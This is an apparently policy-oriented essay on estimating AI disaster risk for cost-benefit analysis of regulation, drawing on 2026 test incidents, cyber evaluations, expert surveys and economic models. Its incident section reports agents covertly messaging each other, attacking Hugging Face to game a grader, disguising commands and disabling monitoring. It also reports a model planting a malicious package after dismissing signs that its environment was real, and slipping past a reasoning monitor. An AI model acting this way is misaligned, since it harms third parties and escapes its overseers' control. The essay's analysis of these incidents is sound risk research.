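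Bank supervisors could have done much of the 2010 study's calculation before the crash, so a lack of data does not fully explain why they took so long. Nearly all the study's loss estimates came from crises before 2007, and several of those crises were decades old. Before the crash, banks still had capital of about 7%, and on the study's middle assumption, one more percentage point of capital would have been worth 0.87% of GDP a year.

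## What incidents, tests and expert judgement say about AI disasters

To apply the bank supervisors' formula to AI, an official would need the yearly probability of a disaster, the loss it would cause, and how much a rule would lower that probability. The closest thing to an accident record the official could use comes from 2026, when AI agents from leading developers broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

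### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that can run commands and pursue a task without supervision, to test how well they could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

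Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had found the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to get around.

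*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists what the agents reached, including five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no sign that any software it shipped had been altered.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and a later search found a fourth. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter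 a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real.

To turn these cases into a rate, an analyst has to divide them by something, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

| What the analyst divides by | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 481 million records in Anthropic's widest search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
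| The 141,000 records in its first search, where internet access seemed possible | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Re-creations of the Mythos 5 case, run with Mythos 5 | Not given | About 80% |
| The same re-creations, run with two newer models | Not given | About 30% |

The first rate covers all kinds of training and testing, while the last two come from a situation designed to provoke the behaviour. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, the official would need to know how often real work resembles that situation, which Anthropic's search does not show.

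Counting incidents is also difficult because the agents' actions were not independent. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents is closer to one event than to 700. Agents were kept apart as a safeguard, but a single weakness removed that separation for 1,200 of them at once.

The evidence also has gaps. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR thought any omission important to its conclusions was noted.

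More searching will also find more incidents. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, and METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A higher count next year could result from more dangerous models or closer inspection.

### What a near miss reveals about losses

Published figures for the cost of the Hugging Face attack are small and incomplete. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time to investigate it. Three experts valued this at $4–15 million, but OpenAI may have diverted the computing from other research instead of buying more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing to build cyber defences, but this request doesn't measure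 what Hugging Face lost. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, but those profits may have little to do with anyone's loss.

Even the $15 million figure is only 1.5% of the $1 billion damage threshold for catastrophic risk in California's AI law. An official who took $15 million as the typical loss from a rogue agent would put a very low value on prevention.

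The attack provides more evidence about frequency. Suppose that at the start of 2026 an analyst thought it equally likely that agents would break out and attack a company once every 100 years or once every two years. A breakout within the year is 50 times as likely at the higher rate, so the analyst should now raise the probability of that rate from 50% to 98%.

The same event should hardly change the analyst's estimate of the size of a disaster, because the loss depends on which system the agents reach and what they do there. These agents were trying to find out how a test was marked, and they attacked a company that stored information about AI tests. If they had used the same methods to enter a hospital's network, the early steps might have looked much the same, but the damage could have been far worse. Aviation investigators can learn a lot from a near-collision because they already know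 how much harm a collision does. For AI, the official has to estimate the loss from other evidence.

### From capability to probability

Controlled tests can show what a model can do before anyone is harmed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to hold for some time. Security experts had reviewed the network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, adds that GPT-6 Astra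 succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that the model has a high success rate on this network. If its true rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But the result covers only one network, the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has also acknowledged that its simulated networks lack the defensive tools of well-protected real ones, and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms.

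Other targets have been harder to attack. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

A success rate in a test is only one of the numbers needed for a probability of harm. For attacks by people using AI, the official could estimate:

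disasters per year = serious attempts × share that get past the developer's safeguards × success rate against a defended target × share of successes that end in disaster

If there are 20 attempts a year, 10% get past the safeguards, 5% of those succeed and 1% of the successes end in disaster, the expected rate is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 disasters a year, or one every 1,000 years. The Zero Energy result of 12 out of 12 is mainly evidence about the success rate. If the official raised that rate from 5% to 50% because of it, the estimate would rise tenfold to one disaster every 100 years, which is still far from certainty.

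Better models can also change the other numbers. When an attack costs $50, more people will try it. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI tools lower the cost of long, patient attacks. But a warning can lead defenders to improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

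When a model can start attacks itself, the number of attempts depends on its behaviour as well as its users' intentions. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This kind of test is closer to what the official needs than a test of skill, though the model may behave differently when the target is real.

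The evidence from biology is less alarming but older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to the steps for making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that chance easily explains.

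Those percentages come from only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't show what a trained biologist could do with those models, or what anyone could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

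### What experts believe, and how well they forecast

Officials who cannot count AI disasters can ask experts how likely they are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The mean was higher, at about 16%, because some respondents gave very high figures.

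Other respondents answered a narrower question about the same outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower cause cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

Most summaries of the survey report the median. An official who finds all the respondents equally credible should instead calculate the expected loss from the mean, which makes it about three times as large.

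In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by having AI specialists debate for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The yearly figures in the table below assume the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100.

| Disaster caused by AI before 2100 | AI experts (median) | Per year | Superforecasters (median) | Per year |
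|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 1 in 650 | 2.1% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Human extinction | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much after the debate as before it. A safety rule is worth about eight times as much when its value is calculated from the experts' estimate of extinction risk instead of the superforecasters'.

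The institute checked the tournament's short-term questions that had answers by 2025 and found neither group clearly more accurate overall. People who forecast well also did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the official cannot settle the groups' disagreement by trusting the better forecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%, and AI did so in July 2025.

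So the accuracy record gives no good reason to choose one column of the table over the other, but it suggests giving less weight to any estimate that assumed slow progress in AI. Faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, though it isn't the same as greater danger. All these estimates also predate the break-ins of 2026.

### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

Surveys cover extinction or catastrophe in general, so the answers cannot show which accident a rule might prevent. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose building the estimate from specific scenarios. They start from the American exercise in which insurers must price hypothetical terrorist attacks. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the street corner, wind direction and amount of explosive all specified.

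For AI, the method would work like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario that sets out the people and machines involved, what each does and in what order.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to price risks for insurers, estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for harmful events that have really occurred.
4. The agency multiplies each frequency by the matching loss and adds up the results.
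5. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then writes another scenario.

Suppose recorded incidents happen four times a year and cost €10 million each, or €40 million a year. Underwriters judge that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 1-in-500 chance each year and would cost €20 billion, which adds €40 million a year to the expected loss. They give an engineered epidemic a 1-in-5,000 chance each year and a cost of €500 billion, which adds €100 million. The total is €180 million a year. An analyst who counted only recorded incidents would report €40 million. The scenarios must not overlap, or the agency will count the same loss twice.

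The scenario writers and the underwriters work separately so that a frightening story does not inflate the estimate of its probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect experienced underwriters to reduce some exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected risks. The agency should keep adding scenarios as long as the next one is likely to be worth more than it costs to write and price.

Their mathematics supports the method less than it may appear to. It proves that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will report a lower expected loss than one who includes them, but this is true almost by definition. The comparison is with the method's own estimate, because nobody knows the true risk. The model also assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If they all rely on the same alarming or reassuring study, their mistakes will not cancel out, and there will be no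 real disasters to use in correcting them.

The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, since it mainly asks insurers what an attack would cost. Carpenter and colleagues also want underwriters to estimate frequency, which is harder to estimate than cost for AI. They accept that scenario writers may favour familiar or dramatic stories, that one failure can set off others, and that criminals could learn from a published scenario. A misaligned AI system might avoid the actions that people had prepared for. Their paper explains how to produce loss figures for AI but does not contain any.

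Insurers have been cautious about covering AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers were seeking regulators' permission to exclude these risks from business policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from the same AI fault. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some specialist insurers do cover AI errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, because these are frequent enough and limited enough in scale for insurers to estimate the risk from past claims.

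Insurance is therefore most useful to the official for small, common harms. An exclusion shows that insurers are unsure about larger harms but gives no price for them. Even a price would understate society's loss, because a policy pays only the people it covers, and only up to a limit.

### How much a rule lowers the risk

The evidence is weakest for the third number, how much a rule lowers the chance of a disaster. The official can break this into two questions, whether the rule changes what developers do and whether that change makes their AI safer.

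Some measurements exist for the second part. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and over 99% of the time against the older model, so most of the improvement would disappear. Detecting and blocking suspicious accounts could restore some of it.

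Safeguards can also hinder defence. Hugging Face first tried commercial models when investigating the July attack, but their safety limits blocked its forensic work. A rule that required stricter refusals would also have this drawback.

Anthropic's review is discouraging about testing, which is central to most frontier AI laws. The company's pre-release checks had not shown that such serious misbehaviour was possible, so a law requiring only those checks would not have prevented the break-ins. The company has since added tests based on what happened. Its newer monitoring would have caught most of the cases, but one monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

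Testing can cause harm. All of these break-ins happened while developers were testing their models' hacking skills, usually with safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's tests. A rule that requires more such testing without requiring secure test environments could raise the risk it is meant to lower. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, so a simple rule requiring isolation might have achieved more than a long one about evaluation.

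The first question is whether legal duties change developers' conduct. Developers do respond to bad news. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that its tests of Astra could not rule out critical hacking abilities. After those results and the July attack, it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it improved security, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was following its own safety framework, but California law had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the response was due to the law.

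The July disclosures are the best recent argument for incident reporting, because one company's report improved safety at another. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins it might otherwise never have noticed. Anthropic then changed its tests, its monitoring and its requirements for outside partners.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, because what they admit can be used in lawsuits. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's admission that some of its agents had disabled monitoring. METR's investigators write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the report, although they stand by its conclusions. A legal duty to report could help, because a company gives up less by reporting when it must than when it volunteers. But it could also lead companies to look less carefully for incidents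 they would have to disclose.

An official who assumed full compliance with an older AI law, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, would have greatly overestimated its benefit. Since 2023, the law has required employers that use these tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. Researchers who checked 391 employers in a 2024 study found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. In December 2025, the state's comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

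Reporting duties have worked better elsewhere. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that American laws making companies tell people when their data has been stolen reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. They could measure this because states had adopted the laws in different years and identity theft is common. A researcher could try to measure the effect of California's AI law by comparing developers above and below its $500 million revenue threshold. But only a handful of companies are above it and there are no disasters to count, so even a large effect could look like chance.

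## Economic models of what lowering AI risk is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much society should pay to lower AI risk. Nobody knows how large the risk is or how far any measure would reduce it, so they assume values for both and combine them with a value for human life. Their answers range from nothing to nearly everything people consume.

### A price for a 1% risk of death

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, but does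 not claim that they gave up the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which money may not be able to do. Jones's full model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. People divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. In slightly rearranged form, that risk is

(1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)<sup>G</sup>

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, G is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending an entire year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's would lower it to 0.625%. Jones has no evidence for either half and tests a wide range of values.

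In the baseline case, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on lowering AI risk, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the average is 8.1%, but the best amount is zero in a third of them.

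It is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years of spending and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and society should spend nothing. The same is true if spending is five times less effective.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 per person that removing the whole 1% risk would be worth at $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000.

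The cause appears to be that Jones's model weighs ten years of safety spending against only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years count, T drops out of the condition, the baseline product falls to 0.3 and the best amount is zero. The model then gives 15.8% only if the initial risk is 10%, and about 8% if it is 5%. When Jones includes one future generation as large as the present one, the published figure rises to 29.5%, but counting the full cost reduces it to about 5%. Heavy spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger than Jones's 1%, the spending is more effective or people not yet born are given some weight.

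In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Jones's paper, one commenter asked how much each dollar reduces risk and feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because in it extra spending never raises the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and assumes that this research uses the same computing power developers need to build stronger models.

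### Catastrophe in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some advocates of spending more to reduce catastrophic risk are longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say they think a democracy should not base its spending on this argument, because the argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for minute reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending, even if it counts only people alive now.

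They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate a 17% chance of one this century from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If the risk is constant, that is 1.85% per decade, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that together these would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

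1. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in it is 5/9, so the measures lower that person's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US transport department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today.

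The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of the inputs. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

However, the 0.1-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's assertion. They ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, the first $400 billion spent would lower the risk by only about 0.005 points. The two papers cover different dangers, but neither has data that could explain this twentyfold difference.

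AI also accounts for very little of the package, since Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. Experience separately supports the pandemic measures. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable calculation for the AI measures, and the paper does not estimate how much of the 0.1 points they would contribute.

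### Trading growth against extinction

Jones's 2025 paper and Shulman and Thornley's paper take AI development as given. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask whether society should build the most powerful AI at all, and what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth it could bring. They imagine a system that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. The economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the system's goals match human welfare, and everyone dies at once if they do not.

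The answer depends mostly on θ, which measures risk aversion in the same way as η in Weitzman's dismal theorem. With a discount rate of 3%, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1 or less, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, so enough growth can make up for a large risk of death. If θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, a value in line with most studies of individual behaviour.

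The 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption about how far consumption already exceeds the minimum needed to survive. When θ is 1.5, wellbeing in the model is 2 − 2/√C, where C is consumption as a multiple of that minimum. The published results fit a starting value of 47,000 for C, as if a person could live on $1 a year and now consumed $47,000. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that money can bring, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 47 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 9%, which is over 30 times the published figure but still lower than some experts' estimates of the danger.

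Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay if the AI were coming anyway. Even when θ is 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year would make up that loss in about seven years, so the figure is less extreme than it sounds. But the payment is for removing the risk completely, and the model has no term for how well safety spending works. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal", but their figures show that a solution would be extremely valuable without showing that more research would produce one.

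### When to slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After a disaster, the technology does damage worth one to five times the output of each sector that uses it, and half of those sectors cannot switch back.

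A sector should adopt the technology when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × discounted future loss

Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and add others as it becomes more confident. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, but almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%, because a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly only when the damage in a sector exceeds what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

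These results depend on irreversibility and learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly through use, early trials become more valuable and people learn less by waiting. Faster adoption may also be better if regulation can prevent misuse. The calculation works only if growth stays below the 4% discount rate, so the model cannot be applied to the explosive growth that Growiec and Prettner consider.

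Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes closer than the others to evaluating regulation. In the model, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax equal to the expected harm they ignore would correct this. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They see the EU AI Act's division of systems by risk as broadly consistent with this approach. The model supports treating hiring software differently from a video game, but it does not show what any of the Act's reporting duties are worth.

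### From small risks to the death of millions

Much of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, where the risks are around 1 in 10,000 a year. Jones applies that value to a risk 100 times as large.

Multiplying a risk of death by $10 million overstates what people could pay to avoid it when the risk is large. At that rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, far more than most people have. Jones's full model partly allows for this, since each further dollar spent on safety is a greater sacrifice. But people might demand far more than $1 million to accept a 10% risk of death, and a calculation based on what they can pay leaves this out.

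The standard method also treats 1,000 separate deaths and one disaster that kills 1,000 people as equally bad. A catastrophe is arguably worse, because children and institutions usually survive one person's death, but nobody survives extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, partly because individuals can have descendants. Shulman and Thornley note that official US and British guidance has recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than accidental ones, because cancer is a worse way to die. They would apply the same reasoning to engineered pandemics and nuclear winter.

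Wage studies cannot show how much to add for these reasons, because no employer has ever offered extra pay for accepting a risk of human extinction. An official could start with the ordinary value and publish a second calculation using a higher one.

### Whose lives count, and when

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion covers only Americans. If every life worldwide were valued at the same $7 million, lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $17.8 trillion, or 27 times as much. American officials faced the same choice with the social cost of carbon, which fell sharply when they stopped counting damage abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens may reject a measure that would be worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of a $1 trillion programme that achieves the same 0.1-point reduction.

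If the danger is close, the discount rate matters less than the choice of whom to count. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises Shulman and Thornley's ten-year estimate from $646 billion to about $945 billion, a large change but one that would rarely alter a decision. For distant dangers, the rate can matter more than everything else. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with a 3% rate, society should accept 30% growth followed by *certain* extinction, as long as extinction comes at least 196 years later. At 1%, it would have to come at least 613 years later.

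A lower discount rate can justify taking more risk, because it gives more weight to the wealth that AI might bring. In Growiec and Prettner's model, when θ is 1, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% at a 3% discount rate to 69% at 1%. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

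### What a slower path gives up

Jones's 2025 model includes the cost of safety spending but no loss from delaying AI. Omitting that loss is reasonable for research that proceeds alongside development, but it would be misleading for a rule that delays development.

Deaths from delayed medicines can outnumber the deaths that a delay prevents. Suppose 3 million people die each year in a country of 330 million, and medicines developed with AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Delaying the medicines by a year would then lead to 300,000 more deaths. If the delay also lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 330,000 lives in expectation, slightly more than are lost. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 points, it saves 33,000, about a ninth of the number lost.

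In earlier work, Jones found that society could accept relatively large risks from AI if the technology also reduced mortality. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might protect humanity from other threats, such as pandemics, but note that it could also make those threats worse. They think AI's own danger is far larger than any extinction risk it could remove. However, their comparison covers only causes of extinction, not the people who will die of ordinary diseases while they wait for AI.

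### From the value of safety to the value of a rule

Even if every figure in these papers is right, they show roughly what a given reduction in risk is worth, but not whether a particular rule would achieve it. Jones does not assess particular rules, and ends by asking which policies would make sense, such as a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are funding for research and governance work, so even their favourable result provides little evidence about requirements imposed on companies.

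A high value for safety does not favour one kind of policy over another. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many scenarios, making developers liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance. If a liability law could reduce risk by the same amount as a licence at a lower cost, the value of that reduction would be no reason to choose the licence. Liability is less useful when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

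The value of a rule also depends on which other safeguards are in place. In Shulman and Thornley's example, there is a 10% chance of an engineered pathogen outbreak, and an outbreak would have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either one alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second would remove only 0.25. Safeguards can also strengthen each other, as when an AI reporting duty supplies information that another safeguard needs.

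At $10 million per life, a rule that lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $33 billion, and one that lowers it by 1 in 10 million is worth $330 million. The first rule would justify almost any reporting cost that frontier developers are likely to face, but the second could cost more than it is worth if it also delayed useful products.

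## Break-even analysis and a worked benefit entry for an AI rule

An official who cannot estimate how much a rule lowers the chance of a disaster can still calculate how much it would have to. This is break-even analysis:

required fall in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss if the disaster happens

A rule that costs €10 million a year and guards against a €50 billion disaster breaks even if it lowers the disaster's yearly probability by 10 million ÷ 50 billion = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. The official still has to judge whether the rule is likely to lower it that much, but this is easier than calculating the exact benefit.

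The method also works for common harms. In 2012 the US Department of Justice adopted standards against sexual abuse in prisons, which it expected to cost about $470 million a year if every prison complied. It calculated that the standards would break even if they spared 1,671 people a year from abuse, less than 1% of the more than 200,000 it believed were abused each year. Readers could judge whether that was realistic because the department knew roughly how common the abuse was.

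### Border checks and spent nuclear fuel

The US Department of Homeland Security had no comparable count when it planned to require passports or similar documents from Americans and Canadians entering the country by land or sea. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the research organisation RAND used a terrorism risk model built for insurers to estimate expected losses of $2.7–5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. The rule would break even if it removed 7–13% of that loss, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to remove 14–26% to break even.

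The department adopted the rule in 2008. The calculation is unlikely to have decided the matter, because Congress had ordered the requirement four years earlier. A 7–13% cut in all terrorism losses also seems a lot to expect from document checks at land and sea borders, since the September 11 hijackers had all arrived by air. But the calculation let skeptics see how large a reduction the rule's supporters had to assume.

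After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered making power plants move older spent fuel from crowded cooling pools into dry casks. Fuel in a pool that loses its water can catch fire. The commission estimated that the move would cost about $50 million per pool and prevent nearly all the radioactive release from a fire, and that a fire at an average site would do $125 billion of damage. Spread over an assumed 20 years, the cost is $2.5 million a year, so the move breaks even if it removes a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of such a fire. In a detailed study of one plant, the commission estimated the chance of a release after a severe earthquake at about 1 in 10 million a year or less. In May 2014 the commissioners decided not to require the move.

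Edwin Lyman, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel objected in the journal *Science* in 2017 that the commission had ignored terrorist attacks and any damage more than 50 miles from the plant. They estimated that a fire could cause up to $2 trillion in damage, which lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 800,000 a year. That is still about 12 times the earthquake estimate, so the case for casks depends mostly on the likelihood of an attack or some other cause of fire.

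### What American and European guidance says

Circular A-4 is the US government's manual for cost-benefit analysis of federal rules. The 2003 version tells agencies to do a break-even (or threshold) analysis when effects without a price are likely to be important. Agencies should calculate how small the unpriced benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile, and explain which of those benefits matter most. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, they should also analyse the uncertainties formally, using probabilities.

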